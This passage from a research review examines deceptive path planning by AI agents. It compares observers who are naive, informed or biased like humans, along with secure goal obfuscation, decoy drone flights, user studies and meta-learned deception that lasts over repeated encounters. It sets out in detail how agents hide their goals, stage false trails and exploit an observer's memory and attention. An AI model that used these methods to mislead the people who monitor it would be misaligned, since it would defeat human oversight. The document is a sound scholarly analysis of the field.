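A naive observer works out which goal would make the agent's movements efficient. An informed observer knows which planning method the agent uses, so she works out which goal would have led that planner to produce them. She runs the planner once for each candidate goal and compares the results with what she sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that the planner, given that goal, would produce the observed moves. If the planner always returns the same plan for the same goal, this chance is either 1 or 0, so she can rule out a goal as soon as the agent departs from the plan for it.

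### Running the planner for every goal

Suppose that an agent bound for D on the example grid goes straight along the bottom row and stops at D. Masters and Sardina's pruned search can return this path. An agent that takes path A to R covers the same squares as far as (6,0), so the informed observer learns its goal when it turns upwards, with 4 moves left. An agent on path B covers the same squares as far as D, so she learns its goal when it leaves D, with 8 moves left.

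Against the naive observer, the two paths had the same extent. The stretch of path B from D up to (10,4) fools only her.

The result also depends on how the agent travels when D is its real goal. Suppose it always visits the other goal first, so an agent bound for D takes path A to R and then on to D. The table compares this with the two cases above.

| Path to R | Path to D | Naive observer deceived until | Informed observer unsure until | Moves left to R at that point |
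|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | Straight there | (6,0) | (6,0) | 4 |
| Path B | Straight there | (10,4) | (10,0) | 8 |
| Path B | Via R | (10,4) | (6,0) | 12 |

In the last row, a move from (6,0) towards D proves that the agent is going to R. Path A is one of the shortest routes to R, so an honest agent might have taken it and been exposed for only 4 moves. Once the observer knows that the agent habitually visits the decoy first, doing so is much worse than taking Path A.

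Many observers fall between naive and informed, because they suspect deception but don't know the method. Masters and Sardina's 2019 recogniser for irrational agents is a simple model of such an observer. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) explains that it uses a rationality measure. For each goal, the observer divides the lowest cost of reaching it from the start by the lowest cost of a route to it that includes everything she has seen, and she takes the highest result. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is efficient for at least one goal, and when it falls, she becomes less confident in her prediction.

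On path A the measure is always 1, so this observer never becomes suspicious. On path B it is 1 as far as D, then falls to 0.83 at (10,1) and 0.56 at (10,4). She notices something is wrong at the same moment the informed observer learns the goal. But lower confidence brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so she still ranks D above R until (10,4).

### Plans that several goals share

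An agent can protect itself against an informed observer by using the same plan for several goals. On a fully visible map, the plans must eventually diverge, but where the observer receives only vague signals, as at the port, they can look the same from beginning to end.

The k-ambiguous plans of Kulkarni and colleagues do not necessarily hide the goal from an observer who can run the planner. Suppose that two sequences of signals, X and Y, each fit both goal 1 and goal 2, and that the planner returns X for goal 1 and Y for goal 2. Both plans are 2-ambiguous, but an observer who receives X can run the planner with each goal and find that only goal 1 produces X.

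*Explicability?* (2018), a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues of how agents reveal or hide their intentions, therefore distinguishes private plans from secure ones. A secure planner must return the same plan whichever goal is real, which the survey calls "independence of inputs". Every secure plan is also private, but the reverse does not always hold. In the example, a planner that returned X for both goals would meet the condition.

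Kulkarni and colleagues' secure goal obfuscation (2018) uses randomness to achieve a similar result. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, the algorithm takes a set of k goals that includes the real one, picks one at random and plans as if it were the real goal. An observer who reruns the planner may discover which goal it used, but that goal was picked at random, so she still doesn't know which one is real. The agent can still achieve its real goal, because k-ambiguous signals fit at least one plan for every goal in the set. The book gives a proof that the observer identifies the real goal with probability at most 1/k if the goals are independent.

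This limit applies only to what she can learn from the plan. If she already gave one goal a probability of 0.9, she could name that goal without watching and be right nine times in ten.

The choice of set must not give the goal away either. For example, an agent might be heading for one of three towns on a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1 and 10, and always pair its real destination with the nearest other town. The set then contains the towns at kilometres 0 and 1 if the destination is either of those, and the towns at kilometres 1 and 10 if the destination is at kilometre 10. An observer who finds that the signals fit only the last two towns therefore knows that the agent is going to kilometre 10, even though the agent picked between the two at random.

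### Choosing routes at random

Randomisation can also help on a visible map, but not always on the journey where the agent makes the detour. Suppose an agent bound for R takes path B with probability q and path A otherwise, while an agent bound for D always goes straight there. If the goals were equally likely at the start, an informed observer who sees the agent at (7,0) gives R a probability of q / (1 + q), or one third when q is 0.5.

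The agent on path B still has 8 exposed moves to make after it leaves D. The detour mainly benefits agents bound for D. If no agent ever took it, the observer would be certain at (7,0) that these agents were going to D. Because some agents occasionally do, she has to wait to see whether they stop there. An operator who sends out many convoys may accept this trade, but it makes little sense for a single convoy bound for R.

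In work on ambushes, the opponent is a player who chooses a response, so randomisation is central. Boidot and Feron (2012), in *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*, model the vehicle and its opponent as players in a zero-sum game, which they solve by linear programming. The solution is a probability distribution over paths instead of a single path.

A made-up example shows why the vehicle loses nothing if the opponent knows this distribution. A traveller chooses between two roads, and an ambusher can block one of them. The traveller loses 10 if ambushed on the first road and 5 if ambushed on the second. If the traveller takes the first road with probability p, the expected loss is 10p when the ambusher waits there and 5(1 − p) when the ambusher waits on the second road. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where the traveller loses 3.33 on average wherever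 the ambusher waits. Knowing p therefore does not help the ambusher, although knowing which road the traveller has picked would.

The ambusher may learn the traveller's random choice of road by watching. Joseph's *Path-planning strategies for ambush avoidance* examines games in which both players make all their decisions at the start, and others in which the ambusher can track the traveller's position live. In the two-road example, live tracking would make randomisation useless after the roads divide, if the ambusher could still get into position.

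### Drones that fly over every route

Root and colleagues consider an ambusher who acts on what happens before the convoy's journey. Observers, who may be anywhere in the city, report each sighting of the scouting drones to a headquarters, which looks for patterns that reveal the convoy's route. For every street, the headquarters adds up the probabilities of all possible routes that use it. It sets an ambush on the street with the highest total, but only if that total reaches a threshold.

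This rule makes streets shared by several routes dangerous. If the convoy has three equally likely routes with no streets in common, the probability that it uses any given street on them is one third. If two of the routes cross the same bridge, the probability that it crosses the bridge is two thirds, and hiding which route it will take does not protect it there.

The simplest example of how decoy flights hide the route has two routes of two streets each. A drone that flies over all four streets gives the headquarters no reason to prefer either route, even if the observers see everything. If the drone has time for only three streets, it must cover both streets of the real route and can cover only one of the other. Observers who see everything and know that the drones always check the whole route can then identify the real one. If they sometimes miss a drone, they cannot rule out that it also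 flew over the fourth street. Root and colleagues illustrate this with a probability of 0.8 for the real route, which falls to 0.7 if the drone visits the three streets out of order. They chose these figures and did not calculate them from a model of the observers.

To plan the flights, the algorithm

1. cuts the real route and the decoy routes into pieces of random length,
2. assigns every piece of the real route to one drone, and assigns each decoy piece to a drone with a fixed probability,
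3. puts each drone's pieces and the other places it must inspect in random order, and picks the direction of flight at random,
4. rejects plans that exceed the drones' flight time or bring two visits to the same crossing too close together, since this would suggest that the crossing matters,
5. picks the plan with the weakest correlation between where along a route the sightings occur and when.

A correlation near 1 would mean that the drones covered a route almost in order from start to finish, which would be an easy clue for an observer. The score includes both the real and decoy routes, and longer routes count for more.

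In one test, two simulated drones with 80 minutes of battery life had to check a 20-kilometre route. The algorithm generated 665,811 plans in 10 seconds. Of these, 13,725 met the time limit, and 6,279 of those also kept the visits far enough apart. The best plan had a correlation of 0.19. Root and colleagues then flew a plan with two autonomous helicopters over a test area of 160 by 110 metres. The helicopters followed their instructions closely, but nobody on the ground tried to guess the route.

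Root and colleagues conclude that, with enough drones and time, one side can make all the other side's information useless. To do this, the drones must cover every decoy route completely. Suppose a decoy route has three pieces and the drones fly over each independently with probability 0.8. They cover the whole route only 51% of the time. The rest of the time, an informed observer who saw every flight could rule that route out.

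Flight time is therefore the main limit. The algorithm never found a plan when each drone had no more time than a single drone would need for the whole mission, and always found one when each had at least that time multiplied by the number of drones. The trials covered many combinations of settings, but the paper's count of 249,750 runs must be wrong, because the factors it lists multiply to 67,500.

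### An observer with human weaknesses

An informed observer makes perfect use of what she knows. Masters and colleagues instead model an observer with the weaknesses of human memory and attention. Their method, extended goal recognition, predicts which goal a person would think the agent has, whether or not the person is right.

They begin with prior beliefs. The usual cost-based recogniser returns to the original prior probabilities at every step. Masters and colleagues use the probabilities from the previous step, so

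new probability of g ∝ previous probability of g × e^(−β × cost difference for g).

On path B with β = 1, the usual formula gives R a probability of more than 0.999 when the agent arrives there, while the new one gives it about 0.000006. As the agent crosses the squares near D, the observer forms a belief too strong for the last few moves to overturn. Path A creates no such belief, and the observer already gives R a probability of 0.88 at (6,1). Path B is therefore far better than path A against this observer, although worse against the informed one.

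The effect arises because the formula counts the same evidence repeatedly. The move to (7,0) changes the cost differences there and on later squares, and the observer multiplies by all of them. An observer using Bayes' rule correctly would multiply only by the effect of each step's change in cost difference, which gives the usual formula. Masters and colleagues argue that each step's result should become the next step's prior, but they also describe this way of reasoning as possibly mistaken and typical of people. As support, they cite an experiment by Vered, Kaminka and Biham in which people ruled out goals too quickly, committed to a goal too early and kept believing in it after the evidence no longer supported it.

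Confirmation bias strengthens the effect. The observer adjusts β at every step according to how well the latest move fits the goal she already favours:

β = e^(a − b − c),

where a is the cost from the previous position to that goal, b is the cost from the new position to it, and c is the cost of travelling between the two positions. If the move is on an optimal route to the expected goal, β is 1. If she expects D and the agent steps from D to (10,1), β is e^(0 − 1 − 1), or about 0.14. She therefore gives evidence against her belief much less weight than evidence for it.

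In one example, an agent zigzags between goals 3 and 1 on its way to goal 2. Under the usual formula, the most probable goal changes with each early turn, and goal 2 leads at the end with a probability of 0.49. The extended observer gives goal 3 a probability of 0.96 by the fifth observation and still does when the agent has reached goal 2. The comparison exaggerates the effect of bias, because β is fixed at 0.1 in the usual formula but rises as high as 1 for the extended observer.

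Selective attention means that she remembers only one of the things that happen at the same time. The model gives each event a magnitude, which is how strongly it attracts attention, and a relevance, which is how well it continues an efficient route to some goal, given what she already remembers. She remembers the event with the highest value of

relevance × magnitude / (1 + sum of all magnitudes at that moment).

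Suppose a firework has a magnitude of 9 and a relevance of 0.5, and a cough has a magnitude of 1 and a relevance of 1. The firework scores 0.41 and the cough scores 0.09, so the observer remembers the firework. A deceiver can spend resources to make an event louder or quieter, or can stage a false event that fits the observer's expectations better than the real one. Staging a false event has a lasting advantage, because the event becomes part of the memory she uses to judge later events. In another example, an agent creates a false trail to goal 3 while it travels to goal 2. The false events have a relevance of 1 at the first two steps, compared with 0.80 and 0.60 for the real ones, and after three steps the observer gives goal 3 a probability of 0.99.

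Finally, the observer gradually forgets what she has seen. The magnitude of each remembered event falls by a constant factor at every step, and she forgets the event once its magnitude drops to a threshold. With a factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, she forgets an event of magnitude 1 after four steps and one of magnitude 8 after seven. If she forgets where the agent started, she measures cost differences from the first place she remembers. Masters and colleagues show how this can suggest a false goal, but it can also help her. For example, an observer who remembered path B only from D onwards would see the agent moving away from D and towards R. If we ignore her earlier beliefs, the cost differences at (10,1) would give R a probability of 0.88.

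Masters and colleagues demonstrate all this with worked examples on small grids. They did not test it on participants, so it is unclear whether their formulas give these biases the right strength. Some of the predictions are implausible if taken literally, such as that a person who saw the convoy park at R would still believe it was heading for D.

### What warned participants guessed

Liu and colleagues recruited 69 participants aged 20 to 55 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the participants that the agent might try to hide its destination and asked them to estimate how likely each candidate destination was. The paths came from the same 40 maps and four agents as in their computer experiments. The researchers cut each path off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, which gave 480 partial paths. Each participant judged 38 randomly chosen partial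 paths, took about 11.5 minutes and earned $4.

With 25% of the path visible, participants did little better than chance. They were less accurate overall than the naive recogniser, even about the honest agent. The deceptive agents misled them more with five goals than with three. With three goals and 75% of the path visible, participants were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity model than about the honest agent, but the difference was under 3% and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise. The simulation gap for the deceptive agents was still positive at 75%, whereas the recogniser already favoured the real goal.

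Liu and colleagues suggest that the honest agent's early positive gap came from participants who suspected a feint. That is plausible, but guesswork alone would also produce a positive gap, because the score compares the real goal with whichever decoy the participant rated highest. Suppose a participant with no idea of the goal assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three goals at random. The gap is −0.2 if the real goal received 0.5, +0.2 if it received 0.3 and +0.3 if it received 0.2, so the average is +0.1. An unwarned group judging the same paths would have helped separate suspicion from guesswork, but the study had none.

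The sample has 2,622 judgements, or between five and six for each partial path. These are enough to compare averages for the four agents but not to say much about a particular map. Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for the human results. They note that participants had little incentive to answer well, unlike a guard for whom a mistake could be disastrous.

### Three ways to exaggerate

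Savas and colleagues also recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, but compared their linear programming method with two earlier ways of making an agent appear to head for a decoy. One was Masters and Sardina's simple strategy of visiting a decoy first. The other came from the roboticists Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, who published *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* in 2014 and a longer study in 2015.

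Dragan and her colleagues had earlier worked on legible motion, which makes a robot's goal easy to recognise. Masters and colleagues report that this work found the most efficient movement is not always the easiest to read, and that removing ambiguity matters more. Dragan and her colleagues' deceptive motion reverses this idea. According to Savas and colleagues, the method starts with an ordinary path and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the probability, summed along the path, that an observer would give to a decoy. It stops when no small change helps, so it can miss a better path on the other side of an obstacle. Savas and colleagues tested only exaggerated paths, citing the 2015 study for the finding that these deceive people more than ambiguous ones.

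Their first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals. Each participant saw 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a single path, produced by one of the three methods or by an honest shortest-path planner, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each of the 16 combinations had 20 participants, for a total of 320.

Averaged over the four lengths, the linear programming method and the decoy-first strategy were both significantly more deceptive than the gradual method and the honest path. Participants guessed wrongly about ten times as often with linear programming as with the honest path, and twice as often as with the gradual method. Since wrong guesses can't exceed 100%, the honest path must have misled at most about 10% of people. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study did much worse with an honest agent, but they had more goals to choose from and expected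 a trick, whereas Savas and colleagues don't mention warning their participants about deception.

The printed statistics for this experiment do not match its design. Their degrees of freedom, which depend on the numbers of groups and participants, fit three methods and 240 people, but the experiment had four methods and 320 people. The statistics may come from an analysis that left out the honest path, or they may have been taken from the second experiment by mistake.

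The second experiment had four goals and 240 participants, again with 20 for each combination of method and path length. Participants also gave a second guess. Linear programming was significantly more deceptive than the decoy-first strategy on every measure. However, the decoy-first path was identical to the shortest path in this environment, so this was in effect another comparison with an honest agent. Savas and colleagues chose the decoy closest to the real goal, whereas Masters and Sardina's formula also depends on how far each goal is from the start. They also did not test the pruned search, which needs much less computation.

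Linear programming and the gradual method did not differ significantly in their effect on people's first guesses or confidence. Linear programming deceived more participants only when Savas and colleagues counted someone as deceived if both of their guesses were wrong. That measure is relevant if the observer can guard two places at once.

With 20 people in a group, a result of 50% wrong guesses has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. Averaging over the four path lengths gives 80 people per method and a margin of about ±11 points. These samples are large enough to detect large differences between methods, such as the one between linear programming and the honest path, but too small to show precisely when during a journey people stop being fooled. The results also come from only two maps, and more participants would not make those maps more representative.

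Neither study tests whether a false belief persists as extended goal recognition predicts. Savas and colleagues had each participant judge one partial path, and Liu and colleagues had theirs judge a random mixture, so neither study tracked a participant's belief over a whole journey. The participants whom Liu and colleagues warned were suspicious, but they did not know how each planner would have travelled to the other goals. That comparison gives path B away as soon as the agent leaves D.

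## Why the methods plan single acts and not campaigns

A detour via a decoy may fool an observer once but give the agent away later, after she has learned its habits. Benke and colleagues work on simulated military operations, where analysts use software agents to represent people such as fighter pilots. They object more broadly that recent planners produce "singular acts of deception" in which the deception is itself the goal, whereas military deception usually unfolds over time and serves a strategic goal. The quoted phrase comes from a paper on stage magic at the first International Workshop on Deceptive AI in 2020.

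One of their examples of strategic deception is Operation Mincemeat. In 1943, British intelligence officers planted false invasion papers on a corpse so that German commanders would prepare for landings in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. The British cared what German commanders believed because those beliefs would determine where German troops were stationed.

### Three claims in one objection

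The objection combines three claims about deception-maximising planners:

- They plan a single episode, such as one journey, and ignore what the observer will remember afterwards.
- They try to change what the observer believes, not what she does.
- They don't monitor how the deception is going and revise it.

A planner can have one of these limits without the others. A burglar who makes one false phone call to get a householder out of the house is trying to make someone act, but he is not running a campaign. A courier who hides his destination every day for a year, and changes his route whenever someone follows him, is running a long deception and monitoring it closely, though he may have no aim beyond secrecy.

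The table compares the three claims with the five works that Benke and colleagues cite.

| Work | Length of the deception | What the planner optimises | Use of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root and colleagues | One mission with several drones | Low correlation between the places and times of sightings | None after take-off |
| Masters and Sardina | One journey | How close the agent gets to its goal before the deception ends | None |
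| Ornik and Topcu | Repeated visits over 2,000 steps | Total reward | The policy depends on the observer's current belief |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | One plan | Nothing, but at least k goals must remain possible | None |
| Liu and colleagues | One journey | Entropy, or a mixture of reward and irrationality | Chooses again at each step, using predicted beliefs |

All three claims fit Masters and Sardina, Kulkarni and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues state that they aim to deceive an observer who sees a single trace of behaviour, and Masters and Sardina defend their naive observer only for a first or only encounter. For these works, the objection is about a deliberate limit on the problem rather than a mistake in solving it.

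The objection fits Ornik and Topcu badly. Benke and colleagues write that all these approaches measure success by how much less accurately the observer recognises the goal, but Ornik and Topcu's agent maximises a belief-induced reward. Their robbers want money, and what the police believe matters only because it affects how much the robbers get. In the camouflage example, the observer knows the agent's goal from the start, so there is no goal recognition to impair.

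The robbers also deceive the police repeatedly and time their visits according to what the police currently believe. This is still a limited campaign, because they repeat one trick and never use it to make a different one possible. They also never revise their idea of how the police think.

The method of Root and colleagues is also a partial exception. Their decoy flights take place before the convoy sets out and exist only to protect it, and their model includes the ambush that the headquarters may order. However, the planner chooses between flight plans by the correlation between sightings, not by the chance of an ambush. The aim of protecting the convoy explains why this score was chosen, but it is not part of the score.

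### Why a single journey is easier to plan

A planner can do most of its computation in advance when the observer is fixed. A heat map, for example, stays valid only while the observer keeps using the same formula. Ornik and Topcu can compute an optimal policy for the robbers because the police follow a known rule and have no memory.

Even a modest memory would make the calculation much larger. If the observer remembers the destinations of the agent's last ten journeys, and each journey has five possible destinations, she could remember any of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, sequences. On a 49-by-49 grid, the planner would have to consider more than 23 billion combinations of position and memory, not counting the observer's beliefs about the present journey.

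The scores for extent, density and average entropy also cover only one path to one real goal, ending when the agent arrives. A planner that uses them therefore has no reason to make a journey only to influence the next one. The papers do not give this as a reason for planning single journeys, but it follows from how they define the scores.

The example grid shows what such a planner can miss. With equal prior probabilities, no path to R has an extent above 6. Suppose the agent first makes a separate journey to D so that the observer sees it there, and she therefore gives D a probability of 0.9 at the start of the next journey. The agent then takes path A to R. At (6,1), which is 3 moves from R, the observer gives R a probability of only 0.45, so the step is still deceptive and the extent rises to 7. At (6,2) the probability is 0.86 and the deception is over. A planner that starts with R as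 its fixed goal cannot find this option, and one that scored the visit to D on its own would give it no deceptive value, because that journey is honest.

Another likely reason is that the observer in many of the models does not act. Masters and Sardina's observer, for example, only assigns probabilities. To plan for her actions, a designer would also need to know what choices she has, what she would lose by each, and how confident she must be before she acts. This too is an inference, but the later planner of Suttle and colleagues supports it. They could plan around the observer's response only after they gave her a list of roadblocks and a rule for choosing between them.

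Finally, an observer who learns changes the problem while the agent is trying to solve it, which Cao and colleagues identify as the central difficulty of repeated deception. An agent that finds a good route against the observer will use it again next time, when the observer has already learned from the previous journey. Cao and colleagues call the resulting delay "adaptation lag" and argue that it builds up over many encounters.

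### A test over 400 journeys

Cao and colleagues define a repeated version of deceptive path planning and test several agents on it. Their observer is the neural network described earlier, which predicts the goal partway through each journey and then learns from the complete route and the real goal. After each journey, the agent receives the probability the observer assigned to each of the five candidate goals.

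Cao and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and each run lasted 400 journeys, or episodes. The main tests used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares with large obstacles. An episode ended after 150 steps or when the agent reached any candidate goal, so the agent could not visit a decoy and then continue to the real goal.

An honest agent, the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues, and Lewis and Miller's DEAM do not respond to what the observer learns. A fourth, reactive agent adjusts its policy after every episode to lower the probability that the observer assigned to the real goal. The fifth uses deceptive meta planning (DeMP), the method that Cao and colleagues propose.

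DeMP is a form of meta-learning that aims to improve how the agent learns as well as what it does. The agent adjusts a starting policy after each of two episodes, as the reactive agent would. DeMP then measures how well the adjusted policy performed and changes the starting policy so that the next two adjustments should work better. The agent begins its next pair of episodes from this new starting policy. The changes to the starting policy are small, with a learning rate of 0.0001 compared with 0.001 for the adjustments after each episode.

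The agent earns 100 for reaching its goal and pays 1 for each horizontal or vertical move and √2 for each diagonal one. It also receives a bonus on arrival,

(1 − P) × r,

where P is the probability that the observer gave to the real goal and r is the reward for reaching it. If r is 100, lowering P from 0.7 to 0.2 raises the bonus from 30 to 80, which would pay for 50 extra horizontal moves. A further term penalises the agent when the observer's probabilities are far from equal.

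These two parts of the objective can conflict. The bonus is highest when the observer is certain of a decoy, but the other term favours equal probabilities and so penalises that certainty. The paper does not list their relative weight among its settings, so it is unclear how strongly DeMP favours an undecided observer over a mistaken one.

### How well the deception lasted

On both grids, the observer gave the real goal a steadily higher probability with the other four agents, and DeMP kept this probability lower than they did throughout the 400 episodes. By the last episode, the observer recognised the other agents' goals early in the journey, while DeMP kept its goal's probability low for most of the route. Its paths were slightly longer. Cao and colleagues present these results as graphs without giving the probabilities in the text, so the size of DeMP's advantage is harder to judge than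 its direction.

They also ran a pirate test like that of Nichols and colleagues, using agents and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirate caught every kind of agent, including DeMP, more often as the number of earlier encounters grew, but DeMP's capture rate was always the lowest and rose more slowly.

DeMP depends on learning, after each journey, the exact probability that the observer gave to every goal, which a real agent would rarely know. A convoy commander might discover where an ambush had been waiting, which would suggest the goal the observer thought most likely, but he would not learn that she had given it a probability of 0.43. The ambiguity model and DEAM don't use this information, so the fairest comparison for DeMP is with the reactive agent, which receives the same feedback.

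The paper gives conflicting accounts of how DeMP and the reactive agent began. According to the method section, experimental set-up and appendix, Cao and colleagues first trained DeMP to imitate the ambiguity model, using about 10,000 of that model's paths, and the reactive agent had the same starting policy. According to the discussion of the results, both began from "the same honest initialization". The two agents started alike in either case, so the comparison between them is fair. It is harder to explain why the paper reports that DeMP was ahead of the ambiguity model from the beginning, since an imitation of that model should start out about as deceptive as the original, and an honest agent less so. DeMP may have pulled ahead within the first few episodes.

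It is also unclear how often the real goal changes. The appendix states both that the program picks it at random at the beginning of each episode and that the program picks one of five pairs of start and goal at the beginning of each experiment. The goal probably stays the same for all 400 episodes, because the agent's only input is its position, and a single policy could not pursue different goals from that input alone. If so, an observer could ignore the route and be right every time by naming the goal of the previous journey. The neural network evidently did not learn to do this quickly, so the experiment shows that DeMP can keep deceiving an observer that learns slowly.

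The mathematical argument for DeMP does not explain its results. Cao and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the update contains a term for how the agent's route will affect the observer's next training step. Calculating this term requires the observer's internal parameters and learning rule, but the agent receives only the observer's probabilities. The program uses a simpler approximation that leaves out second-order terms. The proof also covers the case where DeMP changes its starting policy after every episode, a setting that performed about as badly as the reactive agent in the experiments.

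Variety may explain part of DeMP's advantage. Cao and colleagues plotted the routes by similarity and found that the reactive agent's routes stayed close together, while DeMP's spread into new groups. An observer who learns from past routes will find varied routes harder to recognise, whether or not the agent anticipates her learning. The experiment did not include an agent that picked at random from a set of deceptive routes, which would have helped to separate the effect of variety from the effect of anticipation.

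This work removes the limit of one episode and adds monitoring and revision, but the agent's objective still concerns only the observer's belief. The evaluation includes the pirate's pursuit, but the agent doesn't plan for it.

### Working back from what the opponent should do

Benke and colleagues propose a planner that starts from the opponent's behaviour. They base it on guidance for human deceivers, who choose a strategic goal, decide how the target should react, and work out what to show or hide to cause that reaction. The deceivers then check the effect and repeat these steps until they achieve the goal.

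The proposed model fits these steps into the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the military strategist John Boyd developed to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. The agent

1. gathers information about the situation and the opponent,
2. imagines that the opponent is willing to cooperate, and finds opponent behaviours that would let the agent achieve its goal,
3. works out what the opponent would have to believe to behave in each of these ways,
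4. looks for gaps in the opponent's perception or reasoning that could create those beliefs,
5. makes a plan that uses these gaps, and carries it out,
6. observes what happens, and plans again if events have departed too far from the plan.

For the convoy, step 2 might produce three helpful behaviours: the assassin waits in the wrong town, arrives a day late or stays at home. In step 3, the planner would match these with the beliefs that the convoy is going elsewhere, that it leaves tomorrow and that the journey has been cancelled. Only the first is a false belief about the destination. If the assassin knew the right town but had the wrong day, the deception would fail on every score based on goal recognition, although the convoy would be safe.

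Benke and colleagues call the gaps in step 4 "deceptive affordances", meaning properties of an object, agent or environment that allow an action to create a false belief. A camera that covers only one of two roads is an example. In earlier work, designers usually supplied these opportunities. Kulkarni and colleagues, for instance, told their robot's planner in advance that a request to stir would distract the person watching. Benke and colleagues want the agent to discover such opportunities through experiment, perhaps by provoking an opponent to see how it responds.

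The model has no separate step for deciding whether deception is worthwhile. If an honest plan achieves the goal more efficiently, the agent should choose it through ordinary planning. A deception-maximising planner can't do this, because its score rewards deception even when nobody would have interfered.

The 2021 paper describes this model but does not implement or test it, and it leaves the details of each stage to later work. It suggests that diverse planning, which generates many different plans for one problem, could automate steps 2 and 3. It is harder to get a reliable account of how an opponent's beliefs lead to actions, which the guidance for human deceivers relies on an expert to provide.

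None of the later planners described above carries out the whole process. Suttle and colleagues' method comes closest to steps 2 and 3, since their agent can influence the observer's belief so that she puts a roadblock where it does little harm. But the designers list the possible roadblocks in advance, she intervenes only once, and the agent does not look for new ways to mislead her. Cao and colleagues survey the field in a 2026 paper. They describe existing methods as limited to single encounters and do not cite Benke and colleagues' model.

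Benke and colleagues want a coherent plan that extends over time, but even a working version of their loop would have no explicit test of whether a new deception fits the previous ones. If the agent first suggests that the convoy leaves tomorrow and later that the journey has been cancelled, the observer may accept the change of plan or begin to doubt both stories. The agent would have to rely on its general picture of the opponent to predict which.

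### Older methods that aim at the target's actions

Planning for a target's response predates all five works that Benke and colleagues contrast with their model. Christian's 2004 master's thesis, *Strategic Deception in Agents*, describes a program that chooses statements to make another agent act in the deceiver's interest. Benke and colleagues discuss a conference paper of the same title, which Christian wrote with his supervisor, R. Michael Young.

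The thesis introduces the idea with Danielle, whose car has broken down. She is walking to a petrol station to call for help when a stranger, who is a serial killer, tells her that the phone there is out of order and offers the one in his house. Danielle's goal is to get her car towed, and the killer's "ulterior goal" is to get her into the house. She will achieve his goal while pursuing hers, without knowing that he has one.

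Christian's program is given the target's goals, available actions, beliefs and preference for short plans. It then

1. searches for a plan that would appear to achieve the target's goals and would achieve the ulterior goals on the way,
2. finds the true and false statements that would make this plan seem possible,
3. checks that the target would not discover a lie before achieving the ulterior goals,
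4. looks for other plans that the target might prefer, and adds lies that make them seem impossible.

In his main example, the target wants to pick up a key from room A and take it to a goal room. The deceiver wants the target to carry the key into a different room, U. The program has the deceiver say truthfully where the key is and claim falsely that a door leads from U to the goal room. With that door, the route through U would take four actions, the same as a real route through room B, so the program has the deceiver also claim that B does not connect to the goal room. The target can discover that there is no door once it has carried the key into U, but by then the deceiver has succeeded.

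Unlike most of the later methods, this planner aims to influence what the target does, and it can work out when each lie would be discovered. But it plans only one deception. It produces all the statements at the outset, assumes that the target will believe them and cannot add another if the target does something unexpected. It doesn't model the deceiver's larger plan, so its plan gets Danielle into the house but doesn't cover what happens next. As future work, Christian suggests modelling that larger plan and letting the deceiver act before it speaks. He also proposes comparing the program's lies with those that people invent, but the thesis reports no such experiments.

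Benke and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable for strictly adversarial problems because it looks for a plan that achieves both sides' goals. Christian requires only that the target think it can achieve its goals, whether or not it really can, until the deceiver has completed its ulterior goals. Two sides with opposed goals can therefore share a plan if one of them is mistaken about the facts. An assassin told the wrong destination for the convoy would go there to intercept it, which is what the convoy needs. The more serious obstacle is that a real assassin may not believe the convoy's escort.

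The robotics researchers Wagner and Arkin (2009) took a different approach, adopting a definition of deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. According to Georgia Tech, where they worked, their research involved one robot trying to hide from another. Before deceiving the seeker, the hiding robot checked that their interests conflicted and that it would gain from the deception.

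Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, based their algorithm on game theory and on interdependence theory, which describes how each party's results depend on what the other does. The robot chooses the communication that should give it the best outcome, using a table of outcomes and a model of the particular individual it is trying to deceive.

Suppose a robot can hide in one of two corridors. It gains 10 if the seeker searches the wrong one and loses 10 otherwise. Without a signal, the seeker chooses at random, so the expected payoff is zero. If the robot's model predicts that false tracks will send the seeker into the wrong corridor nine times in ten, laying them has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The same tracks would have a higher payoff against a more gullible seeker, and would be worse than no signal against one who usually suspected a trick.

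Benke and colleagues group this algorithm with the deception-maximising planners because it selects a single action from a known table and opponent model. Yet they describe it as maximising the deceiver's outcome, so deception is only a means to that outcome. The hiding robot plans only a single act, and can calculate the best one, because its table ends with the seeker's choice of corridor and includes no value for what the seeker learns from the result.
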